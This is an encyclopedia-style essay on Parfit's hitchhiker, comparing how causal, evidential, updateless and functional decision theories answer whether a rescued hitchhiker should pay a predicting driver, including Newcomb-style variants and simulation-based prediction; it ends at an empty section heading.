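# Parfit's Hitchhiker Among Agents That Predict One Another

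## The hitchhiker's problem and its payoffs

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A hitchhiker stranded in a desert needs a lift from a passing driver but is carrying no money and can only promise to pay on arrival. The driver is good at telling who will keep such a promise and takes nobody else. On arrival, the hitchhiker already has everything the driver could give, so paying is a pure loss. But only a hitchhiker who would pay at that point gets home.

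The case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. It has become a standard test for theories of rational choice, partly because the main theories give different answers and partly because the set-up is realistic, since people judge one another's promises every day and act on those judgements.

### Parfit's version

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) told the story in the first person and gave it no name. The narrator's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The narrator offers the only other driver around, a stranger, a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The narrator is "transparent", meaning that a blush or a tone of voice gives away every lie. The narrator is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who acts on all sorts of desires but never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

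Once home, the narrator would be worse off paying the reward, and so knows in advance that the promise is empty. The stranger can tell and drives on. In this version, the narrator survives but spends the night in the desert. A trustworthy person, disposed to keep promises even at a loss, would have gotten a ride home.

Parfit argues that the narrator cannot just decide, there and then, to keep the promise, even though making that decision would be better for him. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, and the narrator knows that paying will be a loss when the time comes and that he never takes such losses. He could decide to pay only if he believed he was going to stop being never self-denying, and Parfit stipulates that he would believe this only if it were true.

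The target of the story is what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. Parfit asks whether people who pursue this aim end up achieving it less well. Sometimes they do so through incompetence, like a thief who keeps misjudging the risk of arrest, and Parfit sets those cases aside as uninteresting. The narrator in the desert makes no such mistake. Every act he performs is the best one open to him, and he still does worse than a trustworthy person would, because of what he is disposed to do later. (Parfit did not think this refuted the theory, on which the payment stays irrational even where the disposition to pay is worth having.)

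The story needs more assumptions than Parfit wrote down, and Greene (2013) lists them in *Rationality and Success*. The hitchhiker must care only about getting home and spending as little as possible, not about promises or gratitude. The hitchhiker must also have no means of commitment, such as a drug or a device that would force the later payment. The driver must be unable to impose a penalty as large as the price on someone who refuses to pay. If any of these assumptions fails, the puzzle goes away or becomes a different decision problem. For example, a selfish hitchhiker who had a binding device would use it.

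Greene also corrects the idea of transparency, arguing that the driver needs a reliable prediction of whether the hitchhiker will pay. Parfit has the driver detect the hitchhiker's beliefs, while the philosophers David Gauthier and John Broome, in similar cases, have the other party detect dispositions and intentions. But a driver who learns that the hitchhiker sincerely believes he will pay has no reason to stop if she expects him to change his mind on the way. A blush matters only as evidence of whether he will pay.

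### The dying hitchhiker

Most later discussion uses a harsher version of the story, from Yudkowsky's (2009) blog post *Timeless Decision Theory*. The hitchhiker is running out of water and about to die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a real psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions, and both are perfectly selfish. Ekman asks whether the hitchhiker will give him $100 from a cash machine in town. The hitchhiker says yes, but Ekman sees that this is a lie and leaves the hitchhiker to die. The post used the name "Parfit's Hitchhiker" as though it were already established, and Greene's dissertation later used it as a heading for Parfit's own paragraph.

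The numbers settled over the following years. Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, raised the price to $1,000 and let the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the hitchhiker has really thought through what will happen in town. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, swapped Ekman for an unnamed driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, and valued the hitchhiker's life at $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same two sums. (Both papers date Parfit's case to 1986, though the book came out in 1984.)

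Adding the possibility of death raises the stakes but doesn't change the structure of the problem. Making the driver selfish matters more. Parfit says nothing about what the stranger wants beyond the reward, whereas Yudkowsky's driver gives the ride only if the trip is profitable, so the driver also has something to gain or lose.

### Moves and payoffs

The bargain runs in four steps:

1. The hitchhiker promises to pay on reaching town.
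2. The driver forecasts whether the hitchhiker, once in town, will pay.
3. The driver gives the ride or leaves.
4. If there was a ride, the hitchhiker pays or refuses.

Let V be the value of rescue to the hitchhiker, c the price promised, and g the driver's cost of making the trip. The case is interesting when V > c > g, because both parties then gain from a ride followed by payment. The table below scores "no ride" as zero for both. Its last column uses the usual V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, with g = $100 chosen here for illustration.

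| Outcome | Hitchhiker gets | Driver gets | Example (hitchhiker, driver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ride | 0 | 0 | $0, $0 |
| Ride, then payment | V − c | c − g | $999,000, $900 |
| Ride, then refusal | V | −g | $1,000,000, −$100 |

Game theorists solve a sequence like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. In town, the hitchhiker compares V − c with V and refuses to pay, whatever the size of V. A driver who knows this compares −g with 0 and leaves the hitchhiker behind. Both get zero, although a ride with payment would have left both better off. The promise in step 1 doesn't affect the outcome because it changes none of the payoffs.

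Now let the driver's forecast be right with probability p, for payers and refusers alike, and let the driver give the ride exactly when the forecast is "will pay". A hitchhiker who would pay can expect p(V − c). A hitchhiker who would refuse can expect (1 − p)V, which is the chance of fooling the driver times the full value of rescue. The payer does better on average whenever

p > V / (2V − c).

At 99% accuracy and the usual sums, the payer expects $989,010 and the refuser $10,000. With Greene's figures of a 90% chance of rescue for payers and 10% for refusers, the expected values are still $899,100 and $100,000. Paying has the higher expected value whenever accuracy exceeds about 0.50025, which is barely better than a coin toss. Yudkowsky makes the same point without algebra, arguing that paying is better even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the shift in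 the odds of survival is worth more than $1,000. Because modest accuracy is enough, Greene thinks such situations are common, and mentions parole, tenure and security clearances, where somebody grants a large benefit based on a forecast of later conduct.

These sums compare kinds of hitchhiker. They leave open what a hitchhiker who is already standing in town should do.

### A trust game with a forecast

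Without step 2, the problem is a one-shot trust game, in which one player can trust another at some cost and the other can then repay the trust or exploit it. The driver trusts by spending g, and the hitchhiker repays with c or keeps the money. "One-shot" means the two will never deal with each other again, so neither has a reputation to protect.

The pattern is much older than Parfit. Greene quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each would gain by helping with the other's harvest, but whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it, so each works alone and loses part of the crop. In Broome's example, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. The wolf could let the flock through in exchange for one good lamb, handed over once the sheep are safe. If it foresees that the shepherd will keep the lamb, it attacks, and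 half the flock dies of fright or goes over a cliff. Greene values the lamb at $1,000 and half the flock at $1,000,000, which gives the shepherd exactly the hitchhiker's choice.

In the plain trust game, the driver has to treat all hitchhikers alike. If a share q of them would pay, the ride is worth qc − g to the driver on average, so the driver stops when q exceeds g/c, or one in ten with the figures in the table. When nearly all hitchhikers would refuse to pay, the driver stops for no one, and even those who would have paid die. A forecast lets the driver tell the two kinds apart, and it links what the hitchhiker would do at step 4 to what happens at step 3. This link creates the difficulty for decision theory, because the later payment does not cause the earlier ride.

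### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a tie is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is see-through and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

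Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The contents of box B are already settled, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are, so a CDT agent takes both. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis reasons that if he had taken only one box, he would have been $1,000 poorer.

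An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it has already observed. Learning that it has taken only box B makes the million 99% likely. The expected sum is $990,000 for box B alone and $11,000 for both boxes, so an EDT agent takes only box B.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy, which is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy that looks best from the standpoint it held before observing anything, and then follows it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an early statement of UDT, describes the decision problem from the perspective of a computer program that knows its own source code, holds all its memories and sensory data as one string, and has to produce an output.

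Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, give the example of two working calculators that must show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither display causes the other. They hold that an act and an accurate prediction of it are related in the same way. An FDT agent that considers taking both boxes therefore imagines box B empty, and takes only box B. A UDT agent also takes only box B. In the formal version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among policies, as in UDT, though they note that this makes no difference to the dilemmas in their paper.

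### Glass boxes and the road to town

Newcomb's problem differs from the hitchhiker's in one respect. The agent facing the boxes does not know what the predictor forecast, while a hitchhiker in town knows because he got the ride. Making box B transparent, like box A, removes this difference. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the transparent version to a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper; Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher. In the version that matches the hitchhiker's problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

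| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will the agent leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes? | Will the hitchhiker pay on reaching town? |
| If yes | The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B | The driver gives a ride worth V |
| If no | Box B stays empty | The driver leaves |
| Observation | The agent sees the million | The hitchhiker sees the town |
| Last choice | Leave the $1,000 or take it | Pay c or keep it |

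The payoffs match too. If box B is full, the agent gets $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000 in box A, or $1,001,000 by taking it. If box B is empty, the agent can still take the $1,000. Subtracting $1,000 from each amount gives $999,000, $1,000,000 and zero, which are the hitchhiker's payoffs for paying, refusing and staying in the desert. However, the agent can also leave the $1,000 when box B is visibly empty, and a stranded hitchhiker has no corresponding option. How closely the problems match therefore depends on the wording of the predictor's rule. According to Yudkowsky's 2009 post, Drescher's own predictor fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 whether box B looks full or empty. The requirement about an empty box has no counterpart in the hitchhiker's problem.

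Parfit uses "transparent" to describe a person whom others can predict. Greene warns against confusing this with whether the person can see into the boxes.

Once box B is open and the EDT agent can see the million, it takes both boxes instead of one, because leaving the $1,000 would bring no further good news. An EDT hitchhiker who can see the town refuses to pay for the same reason. A CDT hitchhiker refuses because nothing done in town can affect a ride that is already over. As Yudkowsky spells out, both therefore die in the desert, since each can foresee its own refusal and cannot hide it from the driver. A UDT hitchhiker pays because "on seeing the town, pay" was part of the best policy beforehand, and seeing the town does not make it reconsider. An FDT hitchhiker also pays, reasoning that if its decision function returned "refuse" in town, it would have returned "refuse" in the driver's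 forecast too, and there would have been no ride.

### Three kinds of driver

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the driver has a stake in the outcome because the trip costs money. Models of the bargain differ in how fully they account for the driver's interests.

In the simplest models, only the hitchhiker makes a decision. The driver follows a fixed rule, known to the hitchhiker, that determines whether to give a ride based on a forecast of the hitchhiker's choice. Yudkowsky's 2009 post describes both the hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem this way, with the other party's behaviour a direct function of one's own predicted choice. Most of the philosophical argument about paying keeps to this setting.

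A strategic driver chooses the rule by weighing c − g against −g, and may also have to decide whether a forecast is worth its cost or what price to demand. Predicting by simulation, which means running the hitchhiker's decision procedure on the situation in town, costs s. The hitchhiker's best behaviour now depends on the driver's rule, which in turn depends on how hitchhikers behave, so the natural tool is equilibrium analysis, the search for a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing strategy alone.

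The problem is harder when each party predicts the other. A driver might hold out for a high price from a hitchhiker who seems likely to give in, while the hitchhiker refuses to pay more than the lowest price the driver seems likely to accept. Each prediction then depends on the other. The 2009 post describes this regress for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player could predict that the other will cooperate, then defect and profit, so each wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on their own. Two identical players in identical positions can end the regress by expecting to reach the same conclusion. That reasoning doesn't apply to the hitchhiker and the driver, who have different options and different things to lose. Yudkowsky listed the general case among the problems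 he could not solve.

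## Arguments over whether to pay after the rescue

The hitchhiker is at a cash machine in town, and the driver is waiting to be paid. Nobody will punish a refusal, and nobody else will hear of it. Followers of all four decision theories agree on the payoffs and on how accurate the driver is. They disagree about which facts to hold fixed when they imagine paying and when they imagine refusing.

### The reasoning at the cash machine

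A CDT hitchhiker compares paying with refusing by varying only the physical act and its effects. The ride is already over, so both options include it, and refusing leaves the hitchhiker better off by the amount of the payment, however accurate the driver's predictions are.

An EDT hitchhiker would pay if he had to choose before learning whether the driver had stopped, just as an EDT agent takes one box when it cannot see into box B. But once he is in town, he knows he got the ride. The probability of that is 1 whether he pays or refuses, so paying is evidence only that he will lose $1,000.

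Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent on its way to the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it would take the $1,000 if it saw the million but leave it behind if it couldn't see. They count this against EDT, since economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off.

A UDT hitchhiker evaluates paying and refusing as he would have before the driver came, by comparing the average result for payers, p(V − c), with the average result for refusers, (1 − p)V. When he sees the town, he learns which part of his plan to carry out, but he does not recalculate.

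An FDT hitchhiker gets the same sums while standing in town, because in each scenario he imagines, changing his own decision function also changes the driver's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the parallel case of the transparent boxes, with a predictor that is 99% accurate. Their FDT agent values leaving the $1,000 at $990,010 and taking it at $11,000, assuming that it takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. Even when this agent can see the million, it imagines that if it took both boxes, box B would probably be empty.

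The table gives the sums for a driver who is right 70% of the time.

| Hitchhiker | Varies with the imagined choice | Paying | Refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What the act causes | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| EDT | What the act is evidence for, given the town | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| UDT | The chance of a ride under each plan | $699,300 | $300,000 | Pay |
| FDT | The forecast and the act together | $699,300 | $300,000 | Pay |

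FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and the hitchhiker needs both to pay. First, an FDT agent varies the output of its decision function instead of its physical act, which is enough in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Second, it is updateless, meaning that it does not use what it sees to rule out the cases in which it never reached town. An observation only tells it which output of the function it is now choosing. A hitchhiker who reasoned only in the first way would treat the ride as settled once he saw the town. He would conclude that if his function returns "refuse", the driver must have made a mistake and he is $1,000 richer, so he would refuse.

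Yudkowsky holds that an agent following timeless decision theory, his forerunner of FDT, would pay even without this feature, because it would reason that an agent whose algorithm refuses to pay would have died in the desert. This reasoning works only if the imagined death can override the agent's knowledge that it is alive and in town.

### How good the forecast has to be

Agents who pay do better on average than agents who don't when p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, where p is the probability that the driver predicts correctly, V is the value of being rescued, and c is the payment. This simplifies to p > V/(2V − c), a threshold barely above one half with the usual sums of V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000. At p = 0.7, the payer is ahead by $399,300 on average.

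The threshold is this low only because the price is tiny compared with the value of rescue. If the driver wanted half of V, paying would be the better plan only if she were right more than two-thirds of the time, and as c approaches V, the threshold approaches 100%. Equivalently, keeping the promise is worthwhile as a policy when c is below V(2p − 1)/p, which is about $571,000 for a driver who is right 70% of the time.

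Among hitchhikers who reach town, those who refuse to pay are always $1,000 richer than those who pay. But people who would pay are far richer on average when the comparison includes everyone who was ever stranded, some of whom are still in the desert. Most of the philosophical dispute is over which comparison is relevant to deciding what to do at the cash machine.

### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares judge by the larger group. They point out that followers of all three theories in their paper would be pleased if a beloved daughter adopted FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They find it strange to suppose that the correct theory of rationality is a different one that a parent would have to hide from her.

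The traditional reply is that some problems reward irrationality. A predictor could enrich people for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a rational basis for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. The driver likewise responds only to whether the agent will pay, so she would pick up a CDT agent who was going to pay.

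Their other main argument is about commitment. A CDT hitchhiker who saw the problem coming would want to bind himself to pay, because doing so before the driver makes a forecast causes the driver to stop. If the driver's forecasts were 70% accurate, he should be willing to give up as much as $399,300 for a device that forced him to pay later. An FDT hitchhiker gets the same ride without needing the device or having to foresee the breakdown. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory is unlikely to be correct if its followers want to stop following it as soon as they can. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to handle future predictors differently, but would still refuse in any bargain where the forecast had already been made. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

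CDT's defenders can also argue that refusing dominates paying, because the hitchhiker is $1,000 better off refusing whatever the driver forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison assumes CDT's way of imagining the alternative, in which the act changes but the forecast does not. If the forecast changes with the act, paying is better. I think they are right that dominance gives no neutral way to choose between the theories.

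 The difficulty is that "does better" may not be neutral either.

Intuition does not settle whether the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, even though the payoffs match. They suggest that people vividly picture death in the desert in one problem and the visible cash in the other, and that refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. The hitchhiker in the problem does not care about betrayal, so an intuition based on gratitude is not evidence about what he should do.

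### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit agreed that the hitchhiker would be better off trustworthy and that it would be rational to become so, but he denied that this makes the payment rational. He compared the case to a robbery in which a man breaks into the narrator's house and threatens to shoot the narrator's children one by one unless he opens the safe. Opening it would not help, because the robber would probably kill the whole family to avoid being identified. So the narrator takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, and when tortured he asks for more. Threats cannot influence him in this state, so the robber's best option is to flee.

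It was rational for the narrator to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still in the house. But what the narrator does under the drug's influence is still irrational. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality". He uses this one to reject the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it was rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. That principle would imply that it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay.

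Parfit's second case answers the objection that a drugged man is hardly acting on reasons, whereas the hitchhiker pays deliberately. Two people share an island, and neither can deceive the other. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave then makes himself into someone who always ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is rational. This is a good gamble, because threatening him no longer has any point. But the master forgets this and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concludes that the refusal was irrational, even though the slave was rational to acquire the belief behind it.

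That is enough to refute the general principle, but the coconut case differs from the hitchhiker's choice at the cash machine. The slave's new disposition has failed, and acting on it leaves him worse off than if he had never acquired it. The hitchhiker's disposition got him rescued, and even after paying he has V − c instead of a night, or a death, in the desert. Parfit's two cases therefore don't refute a narrower principle, on which it is rational to act on a useful disposition as long as you still end up better off than you would have been without it. That principle would support paying the driver but not the slave's refusal.

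His broader position has a recent defence in Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*. Many philosophers reject a theory if following it leads to avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theory's own standards. Fullhart argues that such self-defeat is not enough reason to reject a theory. If so, the poor record of CDT hitchhikers does not by itself refute CDT.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill reaches a position close to Parfit's. He proposes using CDT to assess everything, including acts, rules and kinds of person. The right act in town can then be to refuse to pay, even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it applies both words to one thing, when the act of paying is irrational and the disposition behind it is rational.

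*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to reconcile the opposing sides in a similar way. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on UDT and FDT appeared.) The post asks readers to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A hitchhiker who has done so pays at the cash machine, just as an FDT agent would. He admits that paying is irrational by ordinary standards and does not claim that it is rational in itself. The post argues that this improves on MacAskill's proposal, because a disposition formed in advance may not cover a situation that nobody anticipated. Its author still prefers the original theories to this reframing.

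### Blackmail and the bomb

FDT's defenders make the stronger claim that the payment itself is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, thinks this cannot be right. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. A hitchhiker who has reached town could likewise argue that whether they are left in the desert is already settled.

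Schwarz admits that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. A reader of his post passed on a reply from LessWrong that the person facing the demand may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whose response determines whether the real victim ever receives the demand. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

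MacAskill turns the same complaint into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation it is in and what each act will bring, it should choose the act that brings the most. A hitchhiker already in town knows both, so under the principle he should refuse to pay. To show how much FDT gives up by violating the principle, MacAskill offers a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because it reasons that if its function returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

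In MacAskill's story, the predictor simulates the agent, but a commenter points out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, then an agent can take the left-hand box when that box is empty and the right-hand box when the left one holds the bomb, and UDT gives the sensible answer. The 2026 post on commitment removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

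Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, gives the main reply in the discussion below MacAskill's essay. Demski judges a plan by its expected value before the agent sees anything. Taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time and is fatal once in a trillion trillion times, so by that standard it is the better plan unless the agent values its life at more than about $10²⁶. Complaining about the bomb is then like complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it lost. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should score them over that whole process.

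MacAskill is unpersuaded and gives the example of choosing a sandwich. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado, then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Going by your earlier expectations, you should choose avocado, which he considers absurd. Demski answers that this misreads the standard, because the best plan beforehand was already to eat whichever you turned out to like, so an updateless agent chooses hummus. New information can change what such an agent does, but only in ways the best plan allowed for.

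This answers the sandwich case but not Bomb, where the agent still burns to follow a plan that has already failed. Bomb resembles Parfit's coconut case in this way. Under the narrower principle that supports paying the driver, the agent could take the right-hand box, so a person can pay the driver and still reject FDT.

### What counts as doing better

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. When both face the same blackmailer, or the same two full boxes, the CDT agent leaves with more. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the situations that each kind of agent tends to get into. In the comments on his post, a defender of FDT replied that the situations in which FDT agents lose are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if the predictor is merely good. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population.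 He thinks a fairer test would compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them.

Decision theories can be compared by how they do among all stranded hitchhikers or only among those who reached town. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a measure of the first kind, which scores a theory by enforcing it on a whole population of agents. The paper also introduces a new "personal decision theory" and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. This measure makes the comparison precise, but a critic who thinks only the people in town matter will not accept it as the test of a rational act.

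Another of Schwarz's cases is meant to show that FDT agents can do worse even over a lifetime. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents did not have children in this situation, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place remains childless and content. The defender in the comments replied that FDT still makes its followers more likely to exist, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. Unlike the hitchhiker's case, this one depends on FDT agents varying the output of their function in other people's heads, not just in forecasts about themselves.

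Schwarz would rather change what agents want than how they decide. Suppose breaking his promise would cause the hitchhiker guilt with disutility h. If h is greater than c, a CDT hitchhiker pays because paying is then the better act, and a driver who can foresee this gives him the ride. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved such problems by producing creatures who care about others or have a vengeful streak. Most real hitchhikers would probably be rescued because they have such feelings. But the thought experiment describes a hitchhiker without them, and Schwarz's proposal leaves open what such a hitchhiker should do.

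### Which forecasts depend on the hitchhiker

An FDT agent treats a forecast as depending on its choice only if the forecaster has in some sense worked through the agent's own reasoning. MacAskill points out that most forecasters don't do this. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by listening to accents. An FDT agent would apparently regard this as only a correlation and take both boxes. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to pay a driver who judged hitchhikers by their accents.

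Demski is willing to accept that result for some weak predictors. In other cases he thinks a link may remain, because whatever makes Scots choose as they do may also affect the agent's own reasoning. The driver who reads faces is an easier case. As Yudkowsky describes it, the hitchhiker works out in the desert what he will do in town, cannot help knowing the answer, and shows it on his face, so the driver can read it without modeling his reasoning.

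MacAskill also objects to FDT with a series of cases that begins with a physical condition merely correlated with taking one box and ends with a full predictor. Somewhere in the series, an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, although neighbouring cases hardly differ. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a similar series, including an "impersonal" Newcomb problem where the predictor makes the same prediction for every participant. It asks at which step a theory that disagrees with CDT about the standard problem should begin to disagree. Demski replies that sharp switches are normal in decision theory, since any agent that maximises expected value will change its choice when another option's expected value becomes even slightly higher.

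MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing in different notation if it marks positive numbers in that country. Demski concedes that this is a serious challenge for FDT, but thinks that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation also needs an answer to it.

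Even where the link is clear, an FDT agent has to imagine its decision function returning something it does not return, which is like imagining a different answer to a sum. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that refusing leads to the desert, a fortune or anything else. He suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who refuses," which could be true and gives the same two sums for the hitchhiker.

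Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the required operation, using Parfit's hitchhiker as an example. Demski believes CDT will run into the same problem, because physical facts are ultimately mathematical. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a CDT agent imagining a different act need not also hold fixed the initial conditions that led to the actual one, so it never has to imagine anything impossible.

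### A driver who is never wrong

If the driver predicts perfectly (p = 1), the story itself relies on an impossible supposition. The driver leaves refusers behind because of what they would do in town, but no refuser can reach town. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post, notes that the forum's readers broadly agree on paying a perfect driver, although the case is surprisingly hard to define.

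The easiest repair is to let the driver make occasional mistakes. In the post's version, she draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and takes anyone if it is 1. Otherwise, her forecast is perfect. It now makes sense to ask what a refuser would do in town, because a refuser gets there whenever she draws a 1. With the usual sums, refusing is worth $100 on average and paying is worth $999,000. However, this changes the problem, and an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

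The post's own fix keeps the driver a perfect predictor but changes what she predicts. It treats the hitchhiker as a procedure that takes a record of observations and returns an act. Given the record "stranded, picked up, now in town", a procedure that never pays returns "refuse", even if that record could never be true. The driver predicts this output, and her prediction is perfect if it always matches. The post's author later realised that UDT already works in much the same way, since its plans assign acts to observations that the agent could never make.

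This repair suits a computer program better than a person, because a person can't be given memories of events that could not have happened. A driver can come fairly close by asking the hitchhiker, "Imagine we have arrived. Do you pay?" and watching their face.

The choice of repair can reverse EDT's verdict, but not those of CDT, UDT or FDT. In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out, an agent does not consider acts to which it gives probability zero. A hitchhiker who is in town and certain that the driver never errs must give refusing probability zero. He therefore pays, and the driver, foreseeing this, gives him the ride. If she errs even once in 10,000 cases, he can consider refusing, which is better news by $1,000. He would then refuse, so she will almost certainly leave him in the desert. Schwarz rejects the rule about probability zero, and without it the EDT hitchhiker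 loses this reason to pay.

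## Drivers who predict by running a copy of the hitchhiker

If a perfect driver predicts by running the hitchhiker's decision procedure, there is no puzzle about whose refusal she foresees. The refusal is made by a copy that reasons as he does and has every reason to think it is at the cash machine.

A hitchhiker who sees the town may be the real one after the ride, or he may be the copy that the driver is running while the real one waits in the desert. If he is the copy, his choice to pay causes the ride, so even a CDT hitchhiker may have a reason to pay. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal argued this way about Newcomb's problem in 2005 and 2006, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out how far the idea extends.

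### Why a CDT hitchhiker pays

Let r be the hitchhiker's credence that he is the copy. If he is real, paying costs him c. If he is the copy, paying gets the real hitchhiker a ride worth V, and refusing leaves him in the desert. A CDT agent holds the other one's choice fixed. If the real hitchhiker is going to keep his money, paying is better when rV > (1 − r)c, which means

r > c / (V + c).

If the real hitchhiker will pay, the ride is worth only V − c to him, and the threshold rises slightly to c/V. With V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, both thresholds are about 0.1%.

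The hitchhiker's actual credence that he is the copy should be far higher. Suppose the driver always runs one copy and follows its answer. If the hitchhiker is disposed to pay, both he and the copy see the town, so he might have a credence of one half that he is the copy. Paying is then better by $499,000 on average. If he is disposed to refuse, only the copy sees the town, so a hitchhiker about to refuse should conclude that he is the copy and that refusing will kill the real hitchhiker.

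The price matters more here than one would expect from the 0.1%. At a credence of one half, a hitchhiker who expects his counterpart to pay will pay only if c is below half of V. If c is above half of V, he does better by randomising, as long as the copy and the original randomise independently. At a price of $800,000, paying with probability 62.5% is worth $312,500 on average, compared with $200,000 for always paying, because sometimes the copy pays and the original doesn't. A UDT hitchhiker who could randomise would choose the same policy.

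The LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* sets out an order of events for Newcomb's problem that also fits the hitchhiker's and requires no backward causation. The driver copies the hitchhiker, runs the copy, sees whether it pays and decides whether to stop. The real hitchhiker rides to town and makes his own choice only after that, so his choice affects nothing earlier. A reader objected that CDT cannot let a choice influence a prediction already made. Neal replied that these are two people making two decisions, and compared the hitchhiker's ignorance of which one he is to that of someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

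An EDT hitchhiker also pays. If he might be the copy, he can't be sure that he got the ride, so paying is again good news about the rescue. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reaches the same verdict for both CDT and EDT when the boxes are open, though its author is unsure whether their followers would realise that they will choose alike inside and outside the simulation.

### What the copy must believe and want

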